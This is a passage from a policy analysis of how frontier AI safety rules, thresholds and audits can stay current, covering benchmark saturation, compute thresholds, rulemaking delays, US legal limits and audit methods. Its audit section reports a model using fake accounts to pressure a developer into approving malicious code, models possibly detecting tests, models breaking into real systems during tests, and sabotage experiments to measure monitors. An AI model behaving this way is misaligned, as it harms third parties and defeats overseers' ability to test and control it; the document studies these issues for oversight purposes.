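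The sixth technique is a code of practice with a presumption of compliance: "A developer that follows the approved code shall be presumed to have met its duty to test." If a developer follows the code, the regulator must prove that it still fell short, while a developer that ignores the code must prove that its own approach was good enough. Companies gain certainty, and the government gets them to follow instructions far more detailed than anything in the statute. If the presumption is conclusive, though, a developer that follows a bad code has legally met its duty even when the regulator can show that the test was useless.

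Under Article 55(2) of the EU's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only following such a standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request, gives them a "presumption of conformity". The EU's code is often described as giving signatories that presumption too, including by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in CSET (2025). But the code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives the same interpretation. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law.

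### When the test becomes too easy and the risk moves inside

Two changes would make these drafts less effective. The first is what researchers call saturation, when models become so good at the named test that their scores no longer distinguish them. This has already happened to Cybench. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, yet both models solved 100% of the Cybench challenges Anthropic gave them, so anyone who looked only at that score would have thought them equally dangerous.

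Other tests had the same problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building working attacks, but that nearly saturated benchmarks made this hard to see. Newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, made the gap visible. Anthropic reports results on both in its later system card for Mythos 5.1. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

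A test that is suitably difficult in January could be much too easy by December, so the pace of progress matters when deciding how often to revise it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

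The second change is that the riskiest use of a model moves inside the company. According to the system card notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the card. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the testing duty used that definition, it would not have required any test before the internal use began, and it would never apply to a model the company kept to itself.

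The table shows how each draft would fare.

| Draft of the testing duty | If Cybench is saturated | If the riskiest use is internal |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: run Cybench | Fails. The developer complies by reporting a perfect score | Fails if "deploy" means release to outsiders |
| Outcome: establish whether the model can carry out damaging attacks | Works. A saturated test cannot establish how dangerous the model is | Fails unless "deploy" includes internal use |
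| General duty: reasonable care or state of the art | Probably works, but a court may decide only later | Works if the duty covers development and internal use |
| The developer's own framework | Works only if the developer has promised to replace weak tests | Works as far as the developer's promises extend |
| Technical standard, dated version | Fails if that version relies on Cybench | Works only if the statute covers internal use |
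| Technical standard, current version | Works once the standards body replaces the test | Works only if the statute covers internal use |
| Code with a presumption of compliance | Works if someone updates the code; an old code protects developers that run the old test | Works if both the statute and the code cover internal use |

A rule can remain useful after its tests become saturated if it lets someone change the testing method. Internal use raises a different problem, which is when the duty begins. Updating the tests doesn't help if the statute doesn't cover the model, and a standards body usually can't extend the statute's reach by writing a broader standard.

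This second problem is easier to prevent, because a legislature can define "deployment" broadly from the start. ARI's definition includes internal use. SB 53 partly covers internal use through a different requirement. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that the requirement does not cover a limited internal trial.

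The EU code covers models that signatories are developing, selling or using. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by measures such as time, training computation or the number of people with access. They must carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. A model that never goes on the market has no such deadline, although worrying results from the lighter tests can lead to a full assessment. METR's example framework is more specific about when to test a model used inside a company. It calls for tests before a new team gets access, before the model receives new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations.

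A good rule would probably combine several of the techniques. The statute could state the outcome and apply it to internal use, and a few prescriptive requirements could cover controls, such as monitoring, that don't saturate. A code could list the current tests and contain most of the detail that needs frequent revision. Following the code should create only a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so that a developer can't rely on a listed test it knows has stopped working.

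### Thresholds that lose their meaning

All of these drafts apply to a "frontier model", and the definition of that term also goes out of date. Lawmakers usually base it on training computation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. But a developer needs to know before training whether a rule applies, and it can't be sure of a model's abilities until later.

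A fixed threshold becomes weaker if the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Suppose it falls by a factor of *g* each year. If a model needs C₀ operations today, a model of the same ability will need C₀/gᵗ operations after *t* years. With *g* = 3 and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match a model at today's threshold after two years with 10²⁶/9 operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and stay well below the threshold.

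Nobody knows *g* precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives what is probably the best current estimate: about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table applies those values to a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Yearly factor *g* | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
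| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

California's threshold took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. At the central estimate, a developer could by 2028 match the ability of an early-2026 model trained with computation at California's threshold, using only 1% as much. The new model would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The range is so wide partly because the data are poor. To estimate *g*, researchers need to know how much computation each model used, how capable it is and when it came out. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training-computation figure for 19 of the 27 closed models in its sample, including every one from 2026. Benchmarks also saturate too quickly to compare models over long periods.

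Researchers also measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a factor of only 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. That is too low for setting a threshold, because better data can bring a model below the legal limit just as better algorithms can. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, which is how little computation a later developer needs to catch up, but the 60× figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of different levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6.

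The formula may also be too simple. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data, which both help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a developer with little computing power gains less than the formula predicts. Epoch AI cautions that this finding extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

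A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more and more models cross the threshold without being near the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in July 2025 that the threshold of 10²⁵ might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

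Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the rule's purpose. A threshold meant to supervise only the most advanced developers should rise with the largest training runs, but one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability should fall by *g* each year, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026), which focuses on catastrophically dangerous models, favours lowering the threshold, but adds that this approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

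### Computation, spending, revenue and capability

Computation still has practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that established methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it in advance, and companies running data centres could verify it. The report nevertheless advises against using it alone, partly because developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to this later computation.

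Spending thresholds go out of date faster than computation thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. The computing cost of a given ability therefore falls by a factor of about 1.3 × *g* a year. With *g* = 3, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $6.6 million in two years, and with *g* = 10 it would cost about $600,000. ARI's $100 million threshold would hold up better than these figures suggest, because it counts everything a company spends on training in a year. But ARI exempts any company below either the spending or the computation threshold, so it would still miss a small developer that reached a dangerous ability cheaply.

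Revenue appears in company accounts and still measures a company's size when training gets cheaper, but it has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales could train a frontier model and avoid the duties that California imposes only on large developers. Politics can also influence the choice of threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

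A capability threshold targets what lawmakers care about, and it stays meaningful as training becomes cheaper. But developers can't apply it reliably before training, the tests become less informative as models reach top scores, and a company that tests weakly may conclude that the law doesn't cover it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust a computation threshold over time, but not as the main trigger, because the tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. ARI would start with a computation threshold, review the number on a fixed cycle, and move to a capability-based definition once a workable one exists.

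That sequence is sensible as long as the regulator can also regulate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission already can. Otherwise, any model that reaches the frontier with unexpectedly little compute would escape regulation until the next review.

### The case for flexibility and its cost

The Cybench example is a good argument for keeping technical details out of statutes. If a law had named the benchmark when it appeared in 2024, within two years it would have required a test that was no longer informative. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper drawing on industry, academia and civil society, recommends that British legislators put broad principles in the statute and leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely to expert authorities. It also warns against simply writing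 companies' voluntary commitments into law, since not all of them translate easily into legal requirements.

One objection to vague rules is that they favour companies with large legal teams. Such a company can commission a legal opinion that its tests were reasonable, discuss the wording with the regulator for months, and defend its reading in court. A smaller developer may have to guess what the rule requires, and may spend money on unnecessary tests or abandon a legal product.

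Vague rules also make breaches hard to prove. If a rule requires a company to run Cybench, a regulator can prove a breach by pointing to a single missing document. To prove that the company's testing was unreasonable, the regulator needs internal results and expert witnesses, and the company will have experts of its own. If the penalty is at most $1 million, an attorney general might reasonably decide that the case isn't worth bringing. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, much depended on a few ambiguous words.

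This is a strong objection to general duties standing alone and to frameworks that developers may write as loosely as they like, but a much weaker one to precise rules that are easy to change. A regulator could publish a list of required hacking tests, with budgets and passing scores, and replace it every six months. Small companies would know what to do, and a missing result would be easy to prove. At the rate AISI measured, however, the tasks that models can complete would more than double in length between lists, so the general duty would have to cover whatever the current list missed.

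## Who updates the rule, how fast, and within what legal limits?

Updating a list of required hacking tests every six months requires somebody with the legal power to change it. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to make rules, as Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), so the audits that start in 2028 will follow the wording of the statute until legislators amend it. New York's new office can write some rules. At the federal level, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let CAISI set minimum requirements for audits and the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks.

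### From evidence to a binding change

Suppose Congress gave an agency that power, and the agency's list included Cybench, a benchmark that the strongest models now solve completely. Someone would first have to notice that the benchmark had become too easy. An auditor might report that every developer gets a perfect score, a company might report a break-in by a model that had passed, or researchers might publish a harder test. ARI would also make developers file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI now does, because it considers this the ability most likely to advance too fast for a fixed review cycle. The EU's AI Office gathers similar evidence. On 16 November 2026 it gave the AI Act's advisory forum a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

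The agency then drafts a replacement and explains why it is better. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the agency to publish the draft and invite comments before the rule becomes binding, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the comments, a developer might object that the new test costs too much, or a researcher might show that its answers have leaked into training data.

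After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. For a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the wait is 60 days. The agency can also give companies more time to comply. A developer could probably run a new test within a month but would need much longer to rebuild the security around its training clusters.

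### Years for a rule, months for a model

Those waiting periods are a small part of the total. A study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, described in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found that an economically significant rule took about 2.5 years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. A 2009 GAO review of 16 rules found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. These figures are old and the second sample is small, but a recent case close to AI has also been slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

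European harmonised standards take even longer, an average of 6.1 years according to *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, a policy brief from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most of them. The Commission takes about 1.7 years to adopt a request, drafting takes 3.1 to 4.4 years, and publishing the reference in the EU's official journal takes another 1.2. The two bodies have an interest in pointing out that they cause only about half the delay. Still, their figures show that standards without the extra legal checks take only about 2.6 years to draft.

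The first standard written for the AI Act took less time than that average. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, and EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to high-risk AI systems, so frontier developers still have no harmonised standard for their models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the changes.

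The EU code of practice was much quicker to draft. According to Technology's Legal Edge, drafting began in September 2024, involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and finished in July 2025, about two months late. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates.

Agency guidance can be even quicker, because US law doesn't require agencies to seek public comment before issuing interpretive rules or general policy statements. But an agency that wants good guidance usually consults anyway. NIST took about 18 months to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, from a public request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. Guidance also doesn't bind developers, and an agency that enforces it as if it did risks a lawsuit for skipping public comment.

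OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to Astra at the start of September. That is three new models in seven months, or about one every 2.3 months. The table uses that pace to show how many more models the company would produce while each authority worked.

| Route | Time on record | OpenAI models in that time | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule with advance comment | About 2.5 to 4 years | 13 to 21 | Yes |
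| US guidance (NIST's framework) | About 18 months | 8 | No |
| European harmonised standard, average | 6.1 years | 32 | No, but following it creates a presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286 | About 3.4 years | 18 | No, but following it creates a presumption of conformity |
| EU code, first version | About 9 months | 4 | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| EU code, longest gap between reviews | 2 years | 10 | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance |

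*What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, warned that a safety standard issued then could be irrelevant by September. Rules about controls such as monitoring may stay relevant for longer, but a list of tests probably won't.

US agencies can already move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before they collect public comments, if they have "good cause" to skip the usual order. GAO examined 116 major rules of this kind from 2013 to early 2025, and agencies had cited good cause for 71% of them. Many dealt with the pandemic. Outside 2020 and 2021, agencies issued only two to ten major rules a year without an advance proposal. A regulator would also struggle to describe a routine update every six months as an emergency.

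Congress could remove that difficulty by authorising the shortcut in the statute, as it did for rules on pandemic loans to small businesses. An AI law could limit the shortcut to the list of tests and set a deadline for answering comments. The European standards bodies adopted a similar shortcut in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards may skip the final vote after a positive consultation, with comments held over for the next version. A mistake that someone spotted in the consultation can therefore stay in force until that version appears.

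### What should start a revision

A calendar date is the simplest trigger. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, signatories to the EU code must reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and a regulator can't postpone an awkward revision indefinitely. But a review can fall due when nothing has changed, and a test can stop working the month after a review.

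A capability result follows the technology more closely. The rule might give the agency 60 days to replace a required test once models from two developers score above 90% on it. That would have caught the problem with Cybench, but like a capability threshold, it works only if developers test for the right dangers and test hard enough.

An incident makes the strongest political case for updating a rule, and it may reveal a danger that no test covered. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to rewrite its framework. But a regulator can act on an incident only if it hears about it, and the states' narrow definitions of an incident might have left that break-in unreported. A rule written soon after an incident may also fit that incident too closely.

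ARI adds a fourth trigger for updating the rule, which is one developer showing that a better practice works. If OpenAI can monitor its training runs for a fifth of their computing cost, the regulator could require similar monitoring from all developers at the next review, rather than having to average what companies already do. This would keep the slowest company from holding back the requirements, but, like a state-of-the-art duty, it could discourage developers from revealing improvements. A rich developer might also promote an expensive safeguard because its rivals couldn't afford it.

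A date works best as a fallback. The other three could require the regulator to open a review or publish its reasons for leaving the rule unchanged.

### A floor that rises but never falls

ARI would let each review raise the minimum safety requirements but never lower them. It reasons that developers can now revise their own commitments at will, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. If a regulator could lower the requirements as easily, the same competitive pressure would lead companies to push for it.

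The objection to a strict no-lowering rule is that it would keep regulators' mistakes in place, such as an elaborate safeguard against a danger that turns out to be minor. Officials may also avoid adopting strict requirements that they can't later reverse. ARI applies the same no-lowering principle to its list of dangers. The regulator could add a category, such as a new kind of weapon, but only Congress could remove one.

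ARI answers that the rule protects only the safety margin, so the agency could still drop Cybench or replace a costly safeguard with a cheaper one that works as well. This flexibility helps when methods become obsolete, but not if the margin itself was a mistake.

Somebody also has to measure the margin, which is hard because the same attempts can defeat more than one safeguard. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 95% of attempts to obtain forbidden hacking help, so 5% succeed. A developer then adds monitoring that catches 60% of the attempts that get past the refusals, and asks to lower the refusal rate to 90%. If the monitor still catches 60%, only 4% of attempts succeed (10% × 40%), and the margin improves. But if the tricks that defeat the refusals also tend to get past the monitor, it might catch only 20% of them, and 8% would succeed (10% × 80%), more than under the original rule.

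Even that comparison holds only if the model stays the same. If the next model can do ten times as much damage with each successful attempt, an unchanged percentage means a much smaller margin. ARI leaves the judgment to the regulator, with technical help from CAISI, but much of the data would come from developers that want the rule relaxed. ARI doesn't say how to combine these numbers, or what to do when experts disagree by more than the proposed change.

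A more workable version might make the floor difficult, but not impossible, to lower. The regulator could raise it through the fast process but lower it only after publishing the evidence, having outsiders test the new combination of safeguards, and taking comments.

### What American courts require

Companies with billions of dollars at stake will probably sue over updates they dislike. They might first argue that Congress has given away its power to make law. Congress may let an agency write rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a communications subsidy programme in which an agency sets the charges, because Congress had defined the programme's purpose and limits. An AI statute should likewise name the dangers it covers, the companies it binds, and the factors the agency must weigh when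 it revises a standard, because an instruction simply to "keep AI safe" would be much easier to challenge in court.

Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for everyone else. More recently, Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the commission could not modify the rules. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to give it that power.

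An AI statute can therefore let a private board draft standards, as long as a federal agency can reject or rewrite them. It can't, without legal risk, bind developers to whatever the board publishes next. Federal publishing rules are also an obstacle, because an agency that incorporates a private standard into a regulation adopts one approved edition and needs a new rule to adopt the next.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation as they had for 40 years. The case concerned herring fishers who objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats when the statute didn't clearly say they had to pay. A regulator that billed developers for resident examiners could face the same complaint.

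But the Supreme Court also recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. So Congress should write into the statute, for example, that CAISI "shall define 'frontier model' by rule and review the definition every year". Bullock finds that the Great American AI Act would let auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate but doesn't clearly specify what happens if they are not. CAISI might try to fill this gap with its general rulemaking power, but Bullock would rather have Congress set the consequence in law because courts have become sceptical of broad agency interpretations.

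The major questions doctrine makes explicit statutory authority more urgent for a regulator's strongest powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Halting a training run that costs billions might qualify. If Congress wants a regulator to be able to block a release or control a model used only inside a company, it should grant those powers explicitly, because a general power to set "standards" is a weak basis for either.

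Finally, the government must give fair notice before it punishes anyone. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the broadcasters had aired the programmes before the agency tightened its indecency policy. This limits how far a regulator can rely on a general duty of care between updates. If it fined a developer for omitting a test that nobody had thought necessary, it would probably lose in court. A statute can avoid most such disputes by requiring the agency to publish each change, allow time for compliance, and penalise only later conduct. It could also let developers ask for a written interpretation in advance.

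### Capture and the shortage of staff

A regulator that can update its rules quickly also gives industry frequent chances to influence them. Khan argues that a body with such discretion is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it", which for frontier AI means the developers. The public comment stage offers some protection, because rivals and researchers can see the proposal and object. A regulator weakens that protection if it speeds up updates by moving comments to the end.

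Industry influence may be hardest to see in the measurements. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI work with developers, and use data they supply, to develop ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan points out that whoever defines that benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Even if Congress wrote a neutral statute, companies could still effectively set the rule by defining the measurements it relies on. Khan recommends accepting the companies' expertise but publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body.

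European standard-setting has raised similar worries. According to documents from the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned which transparency rules apply to the standards bodies and how diverse the experts on their AI committee are. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

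Independence also requires staff who can tell when a company is wrong. Hyperdimensional reported that senior officials dismissed a new CAISI director, who had experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days, and that much of the remaining staff had been under a stop-work order. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level of funding, Khan expects the main difficulty to be paying experts enough to leave industry, since running tests is fairly cheap. Most people with the right experience have worked for the companies concerned, and many could return to them, so Khan also wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Without enough capable staff, an agency with a six-month deadline may copy the developers' preferred tests.

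### Sunset clauses and audit standards boards

ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and GAO would first review how each part had worked. The expiry date gives Congress a chance to correct a minimum requirement that the regulator cannot lower, and it reassures critics who fear a permanent bureaucracy. But laws can also expire because Congress is busy or divided, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act did in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. Companies that disliked the AI rules would only need to delay renewal to end them.

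Nine years is also too long to keep an obsolete test. A narrower sunset clause could make each test on the list expire after a year unless the regulator renewed or replaced it, while the duty to test continued. The regulator would then have to justify keeping an old test, and a missed deadline would not end the whole regime.

Temporary clauses can also hinder updating. The Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years. Bullock fears this could lock in a framework designed in 2026 just as more capable models make stronger laws necessary, particularly since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass them.

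Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a permanent body to keep audit methods current. They think a standard produced today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year, and that a growing number of inconsistent standards is actively harmful. Fixed tests also create bad incentives. If a rule sets a maximum risk score, developers may aim to score just below it, and once the test questions become public, models can be trained on them.

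The proposed board would bring together developers, auditors, regulators and the public. It would issue guidance as new questions arose, much as the American accounting standards board does, and combine broad principles with some minimum rules. An auditor facing a new kind of model could ask the board which methods were acceptable instead of inventing its own or using an old checklist.

Such a board could move faster than an agency because its guidance would not be law. A regulator that wanted to penalise a developer for ignoring that guidance would first have to adopt it through its own process, with the delays and legal limits that involves. Manheim and colleagues also concede that a board would not by itself prevent capture. The board would probably be most useful for telling auditors how to test and what to report, since frequent changes matter most there and need not alter a developer's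 legal duties.

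## What would a government audit examine?

Before auditors can choose their methods, somebody has to decide what an audit covers. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk:

- misuse, when people deliberately use a model to do harm, for example in a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deleting critical files;
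- information security, including the theft of a model or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Auditors would examine a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance (who makes which decisions and how) to judge how well it controls these risks. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

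### Why testing one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

An auditor may test the wrong model, because developers have many versions at once, including some they never sell. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An auditor who tested only the models on sale would have missed it.

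An auditor may also test the right model with the wrong settings. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anyone testing the public chatbot during those eleven months would have found the filters switched on.

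An AI system can be unsafe even if each of its parts seems safe when tested alone. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help a user who splits the request across several, or who runs the model inside software that lets it carry out a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls around a dangerous model can keep the risk low.

Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its training computers badly. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters, however good they are.

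The argument is convincing, but following it would make auditing much more expensive, because there is always another system to examine. A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor says plainly what the audit left out.

### Dangerous abilities, safeguards and unintended behaviour

To check a developer's tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, auditors need the test questions, the model's raw answers and the exact version tested. They also need the test settings, such as how many attempts the model had, and any results the developer chose not to publish.

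A developer fails if a model crosses a threshold and nobody acts, if staff leave out the worst results, or if the test is too easy to detect the danger. A high score alone is not a failure. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Developers still struggle to set thresholds this specific. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

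Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive "canary" data among the auditors' questions. Auditors can later check whether a model has learned this data, which would suggest that its developer trained it on the questions.

To check safeguards against misuse, auditors would try to get past the filters. They would also collect the deployment settings for every channel through which people access the model. A safeguard fails if skilled attackers get past it more often than the company's framework allows, or if the company hasn't turned it on.

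To test for unintended behaviour, auditors give a model a realistic job and an opportunity to misbehave, then read the transcripts. They may also find such behaviour while testing for something else. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had recognised that they were being tested.

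Auditors can partly avoid that problem by testing the company's monitoring instead of the model's intentions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which testers instruct a model to sabotage research or insert hidden weaknesses into code, then measure what percentage of its attempts the company's monitors catch. A low percentage is a failing result even if the model would never do such things on its own.

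### Weights, computers and internal use

To assess the security of model weights, auditors would ask who can copy them, check the records of data leaving the company's computers, and hire people to attempt a theft. The company would fail if the hired attackers could copy out a dummy file the size of the weights without setting off an alarm, or if former employees could still log in.

Auditors would also want an account of how the company used its computing hardware. If its chips ran for ten million hours in a quarter and its list of training runs and other work accounts for only eight million, the company should explain the rest. The missing hours could be due to failed jobs and poor bookkeeping, or to a large undisclosed training run.

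To audit internal deployment, auditors need a list of every model that staff use, including unreleased ones, with the date staff first used it, its permissions and who monitors it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, so auditors could compare the date of each review with the date of first use, and a late review would count as a failure.

An audit would also examine whether any agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, work without monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists problems in Anthropic's report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes planned controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.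 An auditor would check that both changes had happened.

Outsiders have already tried a limited version of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks.

### Who can say no, and what happens when something goes wrong

Auditors would check whether safety officers feel able to use the powers a framework gives them, such as the power to delay a release. They would read committee minutes, safety memos and records of disagreements, and interview staff privately. Warning signs include approvals written after a release, objections missing from the minutes, and safety staff who report to the executive responsible for the launch date.

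These records also help auditors decide how much to trust the other evidence. A reassuring test report deserves less weight if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the product.

Auditors would examine incident logs to see whether a company notices its own failures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as actual harm, and cases where an internal safety procedure did not work or staff did not follow it. Auditors could compare the log with alerts from the company's monitoring systems. An empty log would be a bad sign if there had been hundreds of serious alerts. Whistleblower reports are another check because an employee may know about an incident that managers never recorded. The company fails if it closed such a report without investigating it or punished the person who made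 it.

Auditors should not rely on the log alone, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests that an outside partner had set up incorrectly. The earliest of the cases Anthropic first identified had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

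Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR discovered a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The wider search also picked up the fourth incident, so Anthropic could have found it without METR, but preparing records for an outsider led the company to look again.

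### Automated AI research

As developers use AI to build more of their AI, the people in charge may understand less of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Leading means that Claude does most of a task after a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result without having to understand it.

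ARI's proposed quarterly reports would mainly give the share of computation that goes to autonomous work, in each of four categories, and the share of autonomous outputs that a human examines. A developer would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI took the idea from the quarterly and special reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

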